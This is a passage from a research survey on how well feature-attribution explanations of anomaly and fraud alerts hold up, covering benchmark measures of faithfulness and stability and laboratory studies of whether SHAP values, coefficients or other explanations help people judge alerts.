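The most direct test checks whether an explanation lists the factors that caused the anomaly. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for tabular data, points out that nobody knows the true attributions for real data. Researchers therefore create artificial cases, alter a few known factors, and check whether the explanation ranks those factors first.

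Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, ran such a test on cases with 50 to 200 factors, of which three or six were responsible for the anomaly. Some anomalies had large, separate shifts in those factors. In others, each factor looked nearly normal by itself and only the combination was odd, as on the day at (1.5, −1.5) in the earlier example. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a responsible factor above one that is not responsible, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, scored 0.89 on the separate shifts but only 0.63 on the odd combinations. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the detector's scores for altered copies of the case, scored 0.59 and 0.50 respectively.

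Diop's own detector projects the data onto many directions and explains each case using the directions in which it stands out. Its two versions scored 0.98 and 0.99 on the shifts, but neither exceeded 0.68 on the odd combinations, which are evidently hard to attribute even for a method designed with them in mind.

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor many measurements over time, reports a worse result. It tested three detectors, one that reconstructs the data, one that predicts it and one that clusters it. All three were good at spotting anomalies, but their internal scores for each variable identified the responsible one hardly better than random guessing. A detector's record of spotting anomalies therefore gives an engineer no reason to trust the variable it lists first.

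### Faithfulness, stability and agreement

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well the attributions match the model's behaviour, and researchers can measure it on real data. Diop replaced the highest-ranked factors with their median values and measured how fast the anomaly score fell, then restored the original values and measured how fast it recovered. The combined result runs from −1 to 1, and a random ranking gets about 0. Across 33 datasets, SHAP averaged 0.52 and LIME 0.34, while Diop's two versions averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Attributions read from the splits of an isolation forest averaged only 0.03. Diop's method also uses the median as its baseline, so this test may favour it over methods that use a different one.

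In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) tested four explanation methods on 2,000 real intrusion alerts from a university security centre in Tallinn, which a neural network had classified as important or irrelevant. They measured faithfulness by replacing random groups of features with baseline values and correlating each group's total attribution with the change in the model's output. They measured stability as the largest change in the attributions when small changes to the input left the model's decision the same, so lower is better. Finally, they asked the centre's analysts for the five most important features and counted how many of these each method ranked at the top.

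| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Share of the analysts' features ranked at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input, did best on all three measures. The order of the other methods depends on the measure. SHAP was about as faithful as LIME and far more stable, but stability alone is easy to achieve, because a method that printed the same list for every alert would be perfectly stable and still useless. The analysts chose one set of features for all alerts, so comparing explanations with that set penalises a faithful explanation whenever the model relied on something else.

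The network also made few mistakes. In a test set of 4,000 alerts, it wrongly marked 14 irrelevant ones as important. The averages in the table therefore come almost entirely from explanations of correct decisions, and a method could score well on them but give poor explanations for the alerts that an analyst ought to dismiss.

Scoring features singly or in groups also affects the result. Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared their method with an earlier one, xNIDS. The two performed similarly on the usual measures for single features, including stability. Kumar and Thing's method was better only on measures that treat related features as overlapping groups.

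Explanations can also change when a bank retrains its model. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) retrained a detector from different random starting points and compared the factor rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 for a sampling version of SHAP and 0.66 to 0.69 for gradient-based methods. Each ranking averages over many flagged cases, so explanations of individual cases probably vary more. After retraining, an analyst could see a different leading reason for the same payment even though nothing about the customer had changed.

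Agreement is how similarly different methods rank the factors for the same model. *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026) applies one measure of agreement to anomaly detectors. The measure divides the number of factors that two lists of top factors share by the number of distinct factors across the two lists. Two lists of three factors with two in common score 2/4, or 0.5. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations between supposedly interchangeable methods were below 0.5.

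They warn that disagreement between methods is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and score sets of factors in the same way. The two lists for the account at (2.5, 1) gave the total value different signs, and both were correct. Agreement also proves little, because methods that share a formula, such as partial decomposition and the mean-baseline Shapley value, share its mistakes.

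### Sequential feature explanations

None of these measures involves a decision about a case. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, came closer to the reviewer's task by simulating an analyst. Their explanation lists the features in order of importance. The analyst sees the first feature, then the first two, then the first three, and after each step estimates the probability that the case is normal. Once this probability falls to a threshold, the analyst declares an anomaly. An explanation is better if the analyst needs fewer features to reach that point. The researchers averaged the results over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

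They compared four ways of ordering the features, all for a detector that scores cases by how improbable they are:

- Independent marginal puts the features with the rarest individual values first.
- Sequential marginal also starts with the rarest value, then keeps adding whichever feature makes the combination shown so far rarest.
- Independent dropout ranks each feature by how much more normal the case looks without it.
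- Sequential dropout removes features one at a time and recalculates after each removal.

Independent marginal scores a factor roughly as if it were added first, and independent dropout as if it were added last. A Shapley value averages the factor's effect over every position, but the experiment did not include Shapley values. For comparison, the researchers added random orderings and an oracle that consulted the simulated analyst to pick the best features for it.

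The researchers treated some classes in each of seven public datasets as anomalous and mixed samples of them with normal cases to create more than 10,000 benchmarks. They explained the true anomalies that the detector had ranked in its top 10%. All four methods beat random orderings, often by a wide margin. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout and were significantly better on four of the seven datasets. This is probably because a case with several odd features still looks odd when any one of them is missing, so dropout provides little basis for ranking the features.

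The oracle needed only about one feature on most of the datasets. In a separate test on 620,000 web traffic records, including about 4,000 intrusions, the marginal methods also needed about one of the 41 features on average.

Accounting for combinations of features hardly helped with the real detector. But when the researchers replaced the detector's probabilities with the simulated analyst's own, sequential marginal often beat the independent version, so combinations may matter more as detectors improve. The journal version, *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2019), adds a search for the best possible ordering, and the best simple method was competitive with it.

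The simulated analyst is a set of random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on the true labels, with a separate forest for each set of features. It has already learned what anomalies look like from many solved cases. Fatigue does not affect its estimates, and neither does the order in which features are revealed, because each estimate depends only on which features are available. The journal version also assumes that a human analyst with enough time could decide with certainty from the full set of features. This is often untrue on a fraud desk, because the innocent explanation may not be among the model's inputs.

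The test also leaves out false alerts, so it cannot show whether the explanations make analysts selectively sceptical. Each ordering is designed to make a case look abnormal as quickly as possible, and it does the same for an honest payment. An analyst who stopped after the new payee and the unfamiliar phone would never see that the account was nine years old. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not help analysts clear normal cases faster. Quicker verdicts on true anomalies could reflect higher sensitivity or just a more lenient criterion, and we can't tell which without a false-alarm rate.

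### When true and false alerts have similar explanations

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a 2026 manuscript, directly compares the explanations of true and false alerts. It uses a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The researchers trained four models and set each threshold so that no more than 1% of honest payments in a validation sample would raise an alert. On new data the models caught between 79% and 83% of the frauds, but at most 19% of the alerts were true, because honest payments outnumbered frauds by nearly 600 to 1.

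For each alert, the researchers calculated how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, came from the three largest factors. In the example at the start, the new payee, the unfamiliar phone and the amount make up 0.74 of 0.91, or 81%. The average share was about 54% for true alerts and 55% for false ones, and the two groups overlapped substantially. This is unsurprising, since the same model gave both kinds of alert their high scores.

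These results give little support to the idea that an analyst can recognise a false alert by the shape of its explanation, for example by seeing many weak reasons where a real fraud would have a concentrated list of a few strong ones. If concentrated lists are equally common among true and false alerts, seeing one does not change the probability of fraud, which stays at 19% or less. An analyst who upheld only the alerts with concentrated lists would dismiss frauds and honest payments at the same rate, which is blanket scepticism with a d' of about zero.

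Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, also found closely matching explanations among alerts about trading in Indian index options. Their autoencoder flagged 41 days in 2024, including all ten that the regulator had identified as manipulated. They computed exact Shapley values and compared each unconfirmed day with the average identified day. The similarity averaged 0.989, on a measure that is 1 when the factors have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

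Chen and Hybinette take this as evidence that some of the unconfirmed days were also manipulated. But the result would be the same if those days were false alerts that resembled true ones. High similarity scores are also easy to get because the model has only three factors. Across all alerts, the factors had shares of about 41%, 39% and 21%, and a day with three equal shares would still score 0.96 against that profile. Chen and Hybinette also caution that the shared profile might describe extreme days in general.

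Explanations can also differ between true and false alerts outside anomaly detection. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) examined two models that detect biased news writing. False positives had larger attributions than true positives in one model and smaller attributions in the other. To use such a difference, a reviewer would have to know its direction for the specific model and check it again after each retraining.

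The content of the factors can still help an analyst when their shape does not, because the analyst can compare it with facts missing from the model's data. In *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention*, a study of insurance fraud, the false positives were generally valid claims for large sums. A reviewer who sees the size of a claim at the top of the list can ask for the invoices. Chen and Hybinette's two highest-scoring unconfirmed days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's general election results came out. A reviewer would recognise the results as an innocent reason for wild prices, although a manipulator could also have used the turmoil as cover. The card-payment study could not test whether content helps, because nearly all the inputs in its dataset are anonymous.

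Some factors give a reviewer little to check. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) reports that the leading factors in a model of cryptocurrency fraud included transaction value, year and day of the week. Different types of fraud had overlapping attributions, and the paper argues that auditors cannot reliably separate laundering from legitimate heavy trading without seeing the pattern of transfers. *CyberShapley* (2025) describes a similar problem with security alerts, where explanations based on low-level inputs need further analysis before an analyst can understand what happened.

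### Faithful explanations of wrong alerts

An explanation can pass computational tests even when the alert is false. Suppose a bank's model learned during a wave of phone thefts that a new phone is a strong sign of fraud, and the thefts have since stopped. The model now raises false alerts for customers who have just bought a phone, and a faithful explanation lists the new phone as the top factor. That explanation passes the tests because replacing the factor lowers the score, small changes to the payment leave the list the same, and several methods agree on it.

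Siddiqui and colleagues note in the journal version that an explanation method has no information about whether the detector is bad. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), which compares SHAP with explanations that follow logically from the model, likewise concludes that an attribution's validity as a security finding depends on the model's accuracy. Planting causes does not remove the problem, because every planted case is a real anomaly, whereas a false alert may have no such cause.

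Fidelity still matters, because disproving a listed reason weakens an alert only if that reason raised the score. But computational tests cannot show whether analysts check the reasons, and in research with fraud analysts, computed measures of this kind did not predict how the analysts rated the explanations.

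## Theories of why a list of factors could help or mislead

Even a faithful list helps only if the analyst uses it well. Researchers have proposed several theories of how people respond to reasons, which differ on whether a list should make analysts more selective, more trusting or neither.

### No new facts about the case

Software computes an attribution from the model and the inputs. Someone who had both could work out the list unaided, so it contains no further fact about whether the payment is fraudulent. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often every combination of evidence goes with fraud and always takes the action with the best expected result. Write X for the inputs, Ŷ for the model's output, Z for the explanation, and R for the best average result the ideal decision-maker can achieve with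 the information in brackets. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

because Z is a fixed function of X and Ŷ, and processing information cannot add to it. For the same reason, an ideal decision-maker with all the inputs would not need the score either.

A list can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, as all analysts do. Guo and colleagues describe two ways of falling short. Some people cannot extract all the information in the inputs, and may find a short list easier to use than dozens of raw fields. Others understand the evidence but choose badly, perhaps because they are rushed. They can compare the listed reasons with their own idea of what matters to estimate how likely the model is to be right, which someone who knows nothing about the task cannot do.

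Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, use causal diagrams to reach a similar result. They prove that an explanation derived only from the model cannot help a person recognise the model's errors unless the person already knows something about the task. Their example is an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string of characters with sport, but not whether the link is correct.

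A person who knows the task can judge whether a factor is relevant and whether it moves the score in the right direction. A fraud analyst might object that a customer's surname has no bearing on fraud, or that a nine-year-old account should lower the score, not raise it. Chen and colleagues add that people may learn from explanations over time. For example, a model that detects fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, which puzzles most readers until they realise that people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street.

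The proof by Guo and colleagues assumes that the decision-maker can see every input. On a fraud desk, the model may use 200 inputs while the analyst's screen shows only 20, so the analyst might learn that "phone is new to the bank" only from the list. The bank could have displayed that fact without its attribution of +0.24. An experiment that compares a list of factors with a score alone should therefore show both groups the same inputs. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the effect of the extra data for an effect of the attributions.

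Even if the analyst can already see the inputs, a list can direct attention to one of them or expose a data error, such as an amount recorded in the wrong currency. It can also prompt the analyst to check a listed reason against information the model did not use. Suppose an alert has a 15% chance of being fraud, and the list leads the analyst to look up whether the customer registered the new phone at a branch. Branch records confirm this for 40% of false alerts but only 2% of true ones. A confirmation then lowers the chance of fraud to about 0.9%, and the lack of one raises it to about 22%. All of that information comes from the branch record, so the list helps only if the analyst would not have checked the record without it.

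### When checking is worth the cost

Whether an analyst checks an anomaly score may depend on the effort involved. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People can accept the AI's answer, check it, or do the task themselves, and they weigh the effort of each option against its likely benefit. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than the alternatives.

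Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make the AI's answers much easier to check. In one task, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its answer by listing ingredients. Checking every ingredient takes about as much effort as judging the meal, so the list gives people little reason to change their approach.

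A simple rule captures the idea. Let p be the analyst's estimate of the chance that an unchecked decision would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision, and c the cost of a check. (This c has nothing to do with the criterion.) If a check always reveals the truth, the analyst should check when

pL > c

| | p | L | pL | c | Does the analyst check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 12 | No |
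| List makes checking cheaper | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| List also makes the alert more convincing | 0.04 | 100 | 4 | 6 | No |

The same list can thus encourage or discourage checking, depending on whether it affects the cost of checking or the analyst's belief more. The benefit of checking also depends on how many mistakes the check finds. If smearing leads the analyst to the wrong factor and the check finds only half of all mistakes, the expected benefit in the second row drops from 10 to 5, which is less than the cost.

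The direction of the effect also depends on what the analyst does by default. An analyst who normally upholds alerts is wrong when an alert is false, so a convincing list lowers p. But in the invented queue, where 85% of alerts are false, a busy analyst might dismiss alerts by default. That analyst is wrong when an alert is true, so a convincing list raises p and encourages a check. Experiments in which the AI is usually right may therefore be a poor guide to queues where most alerts are false.

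In practice people also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who searches an AI's draft for an error. If the reviewer finds it worth checking at all, the share of drafts that go out with an error is

m × t / (D − R)

where t is the average time needed to find an error that is present, D is the cost of missing it and R is the cost of repairing it, all in minutes. The factor m measures overtrust, so m = 2 means that the reviewer thinks errors are half as common as they are. The AI's own error rate does not appear, because the reviewer searches a worse draft for longer. With t = 5, D = 600, R = 10 and no overtrust, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. An explanation that halves the search time but also makes the reviewer believe errors are half as common leaves this figure unchanged. If the reviewer comes to believe they are a third as common,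 it rises to about 1.3%, even though each check has become easier.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer's belief about a drafter's error rate affected its checking. When the instructions gave the error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Evidence from people is more indirect. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the underlying evidence more, while those who trusted it more tended to use its explanations. The correlations were small, and they do not show whether trust caused the difference.

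Treating the effort of checking as a single value c is also a simplification. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes checking as taking little effort at first, when it catches obvious errors, and increasingly more when it requires outside records or an expert. A factor list might speed up only the easy checks.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for their account in five experiments with mazes, but they deliberately minimised differences in trust. Their results therefore provide little evidence about cases in which a list lowers p.

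### Can the analyst verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is quick even when finding it would take a long time. Even here, the check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out.

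Most factor lists offer no such path. Fok and Weld point out that a model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the honest traveller who bought a phone at the airport. It can also be right for a bad reason. An analyst who finds a harmless explanation for the new phone may dismiss the alert even though a thief has the customer's password. An analyst who avoids that mistake still has to investigate from the beginning. At best, a list reveals an obvious flaw, such as a lung-cancer model's reliance on a mark outside the lung.

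Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. But they decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five successes also involved mazes and question answering, so the type of task may account for some of the difference.

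Their standard of success does not suit alert queues well. The model has flagged every case, so "the AI alone" would uphold all of them. In the invented queue, it would be right in 150 of 1,000 cases, while the analyst who sees only scores is right in 630. Analysts can easily beat the model, so the useful comparison is between analysts with and without the list.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim itself, arguing that an explanation can help without revealing the answer if it leads people to make better use of what they already know. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about students would not help an analyst verify a particular payment, but it could prompt the analyst to give more weight to a student's account of it.

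Much of this disagreement depends on what "verify" means. If the explanation must by itself show whether the answer is correct, Fok and Weld's claim is testable but probably too strong, as the branch-record example suggests. They also allow for partial verification, such as a drawing of 90% of the path, which makes the answer easier to check. On that reading, their claim is close to the cost-benefit account and hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which explanations count as allowing verification.

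Some alerts are easier to verify than others, whatever the explanation. An analyst may be able to settle a fraud alert by phoning the customer to ask whether they authorised the payment. A deterioration alert is about something that has not happened yet, so a nurse can confirm every reading on the list and still not know whether the patient will get worse.

### Any reason may persuade

People may be swayed by being given any reason at all, whereas the accounts so far assume that they respond to its content. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to use a photocopier ahead of other people. People agreed more often when the request included a reason, even the empty one "because I have to make copies". The empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger, so the effect may be weaker when more is at stake.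 Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite a study in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. The table shows the average rate at which each group followed the advice, and d' and c calculated from those averages, with acceptance of correct advice counted as a hit.

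| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | −0.51 |

The extra detail made people more willing to accept the advice but no better at judging it. Showing the two verdicts increased acceptance when they agreed and made almost no difference when they conflicted. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed.

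Participants who also received written explanations made slightly more correct decisions. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to participants accepting the AI's output more often when it was usually right, not to their detecting its errors better. In a queue where most alerts are false, accepting the output more often would lead to more wrong decisions.

A factor list could have a similar effect. A score rarely passes the threshold unless several factors raise it, so nearly every alert comes with reasons that seem to support one another. A new payee, a new phone and a large sum look like three independent pieces of evidence, although one model weighted all three and may have made the same error with each.

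However, a list of factors might have no visible effect on analysts who already uphold almost every flag, because they have little room to become more trusting. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which people accepted algorithmic advice without any explanation.

### Reasons that fit a prior view

Another theory is that people are persuaded mainly by reasons they already believe. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, summarises the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's description of confirmation bias, which affects how people search for, interpret and remember evidence. An analyst who suspects fraud might notice the new payee at the top of the list and skip the line about the account being nine years old. An analyst who thinks the customer is honest might do the reverse.

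*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls a related tendency "explanation confirmation bias". It cites an earlier study in which explanations that supported participants' own assessment reassured them, whether or not that assessment was correct. While preparing their experiment, the researchers noticed that they too rated an explanation highly if it highlighted the words they would have picked.

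Chen and colleagues measured the effect with invented profiles that gave a person's age and education. Each profile came with a prediction and an explanation that named one of the two factors as more important, and participants judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The main comparison covered 70 participants who believed education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the prediction 90.7% of the time when the explanation named education and 83.6% when it named age, although the predictions were the same.

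In another group, the factors appeared only as "feature A" and "feature B", so participants could hardly judge the reasons. They agreed with 70.6% of all predictions, compared with 54.3% among people who saw the real names. Knowledge of the task evidently made people more willing to disagree. But the experiment measured only agreement, so it cannot show whether people disagreed with the right predictions.

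That gap matters because accepting a reason that fits one's beliefs can be sensible. Guo and colleagues describe comparing a model's reasons with one's own beliefs as a way for imperfect decision-makers to estimate whether the model is right. This works only if the model's reasons look odd more often when it is wrong. In fraud detection, wrong answers may often come with equally plausible reasons, because a classifier trained on analysts' past verdicts will tend to reproduce their beliefs, including mistaken ones, and those beliefs will then appear in its explanations as reasons.

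### Predictions that separate the accounts

To distinguish these accounts, researchers need to know which alerts were true and then vary something on which the accounts disagree.

| Account | What to vary | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Access to facts the model lacks, such as case notes or a call to the customer | The list raises d' only when analysts have access, provided everyone can see the model's inputs |
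| Cost-benefit | The effort of a check and the loss from a mistake | Analysts open more records and make more calls when checks are cheap or mistakes are costly |
| Verifiability | Whether the explanation can settle the case, with the same reading time | d' rises only for explanations that can settle it |
| Persuasion | Real reasons or empty ones | Both make analysts uphold more true and false alerts, with no change in d' |
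| Confirmation | Whether the reasons fit a view the analyst recorded beforehand | Fitting reasons strengthen that view and conflicting ones have less effect, whether or not the alert is true |

Researchers can test the confirmation account only if analysts give an opinion before they see the list. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 already use this sequential procedure.

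The cost-benefit and persuasion accounts are the hardest to separate, because under both, a convincing list can make analysts uphold more false alerts. Increasing the loss from a mistake should help distinguish them. In the last row of the earlier example, the analyst stopped checking because pL was 4 and a check cost 6. If the loss doubles to 200, pL becomes 8 and the analyst should start checking again. If the list persuades analysts regardless of the possible loss, they should keep upholding the false alerts.

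## Laboratory experiments with students and online participants

In a laboratory, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept it. Most researchers have recruited students or online workers, and few have asked participants to review alerts.

### Judging alerts with and without SHAP values

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, set the task closest to an analyst's. They asked 159 people whether a classifier's alerts were right. People always saw the model's inputs and score, and sometimes also saw SHAP values.

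In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course reviewed people whom a model had flagged as earning more than $50,000 a year. The model used five facts from census records. The students judged each of ten alerts twice, first without the SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 0.59 without the values and 0.61 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.346).

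Such a result can mean that the explanation makes no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Weerts and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 0.05, and the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction. Their test statistics imply a gain of about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 3.5. In a separate round, students reported nearly the same mental effort with SHAP values (4.81 out of 9) as without them (4.74).

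Judging each alert twice may have hidden part of the effect, since students could keep the answer they had just given. The second experiment avoided this with a crossover design. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, reviewed a model's predictions of whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics. One group saw SHAP values for half of the cases, and the other group saw them for the other half. The SHAP values again had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate is much less precise than in the first experiment, with a 95% interval that runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. The evidence for equivalence therefore comes from the first experiment alone.

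Weerts and colleagues had expected SHAP values to help more when the reasons were sensible. To measure this, they asked 20 students beforehand how much each feature ought to matter in each case, then compared the answers with the SHAP values. How closely the two agreed made no significant difference to whether seeing the SHAP values helped. Participants did tend to make more mistakes on cases where the SHAP values matched intuition, even when they were not shown the values. This result (p = 0.026) did not meet the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. If the effect is real, it would fit the worry that false alerts are hardest to recognise when the reasons for them are plausible.

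The lists did change what people thought about. After each case in the second experiment, participants wrote down their reasoning. In five of the 14 cases, those who saw SHAP values seemed to reason differently from those who did not:

| Feature | SHAP value | Mentioned without SHAP values | Mentioned with SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absences (first case) | 0.08 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
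| Earlier failures | 0.05 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Absences (second case) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Paid maths classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The researchers chose these cases because the replies were worded so differently, so the table overstates the typical effect. They found no case in which the list led people to ignore a feature that others had used. This is mildly reassuring about omission errors, but participants could see only 13 features and had no other records to neglect.

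Students in the first experiment also discussed the cases in groups and wrote 22 reports. They mentioned the feature values most often as evidence, followed by the model's score. They took SHAP values that made sense to them as a sign that the alert was right, and usually adjusted the score in their heads when the values looked odd. A list of SHAP values rarely changed their initial view. Weerts and colleagues find the reliance on the score worrying, because a raw score of 0.8 often does not correspond to an 80% chance of being right. However, the reports are recollections and may not match what the students did.

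The list redirected attention without improving accuracy, which is roughly what the information account predicts when participants can already see the inputs and can't look anything up. The students may still have become more trusting or more sceptical, but Weerts and colleagues did not report results for true and false alerts separately, so neither d' nor the criterion can be calculated.

### Real and random attributions

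In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test data came from New York, so the New York model was the right answer. Each worker made ten comparisons. Some saw bar charts of SHAP values, some saw charts from two kinds of linear regression, and some saw charts of random numbers as a placebo.

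Workers with SHAP values chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for those with random numbers. The regression charts did no better than the placebo, at 54.2% and 50.9%. The benefit of SHAP values varied with the data. With 19 numeric features, workers scored 52.6% with SHAP values and 49.5% with random ones. With eight more features, most of them categorical, they scored 69.5% with SHAP values and 60.2% with random ones.

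Random bars should give 50% accuracy, so something else on the screen must have helped. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was correct in six of the ten comparisons in the larger dataset and five in the smaller. Without the placebo, a researcher might have credited the SHAP values with the whole rise from 50% to 69.5%, although they added only about 9 points over the random bars.

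Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results cannot show whether a random list is worse than no explanation. Participants also judged models, whereas analysts judge cases. Their task was closer to that of a manager choosing between two fraud models.

### Transparent models and missed mistakes

If people can catch a bad reason, they should find it easiest with a simple model that shows its workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients, including $350,000 for each bathroom.

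The important case was a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. The coefficients showed the cause of this mistake, but in the first two experiments participants who saw them stayed closer to the wrong price than those who saw only the prediction. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, converted from the published test statistics. A positive number means participants who saw the coefficients corrected the price less.

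| Experiment | People compared | Effect of showing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices scaled down to US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimates before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4: no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: warning that the flat is unusual | 403 | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. People busy with the coefficients apparently did not notice that the flat was unusual. In the third experiment, participants had already estimated the prices of all 12 flats before seeing the model, which gave them a chance to notice. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the difference disappeared. The message also led participants overall to depart further from the model's price.

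For ordinary flats, people followed a two-feature model with visible coefficients no more closely than an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so a survey alone would have suggested a difference in trust that their behaviour did not show. The second experiment did not replicate the difference in confidence.

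These effects are small to moderate and apply to one very unusual kind of flat. When the flat had two bathrooms instead of three, showing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price. Readers of a coefficient list also have to multiply each coefficient by the flat's value to get its contribution. A fraud desk's factor list already gives the contribution, as in "+0.31 for a new payee", so it may cause less overload. Dinu and colleagues, who used similar participants and also asked about housing prices, found no evidence that the number of features shown affected people's choices.

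### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all the earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will make them more accurate, whether or not they understand its reasons.

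To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, screened them, and kept about 100 in each condition. The workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the logic questions, it was a short argument by a human expert.

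On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer highlighted. The difference between the last two was not significant (p = 0.24), and the other tasks gave the same result. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

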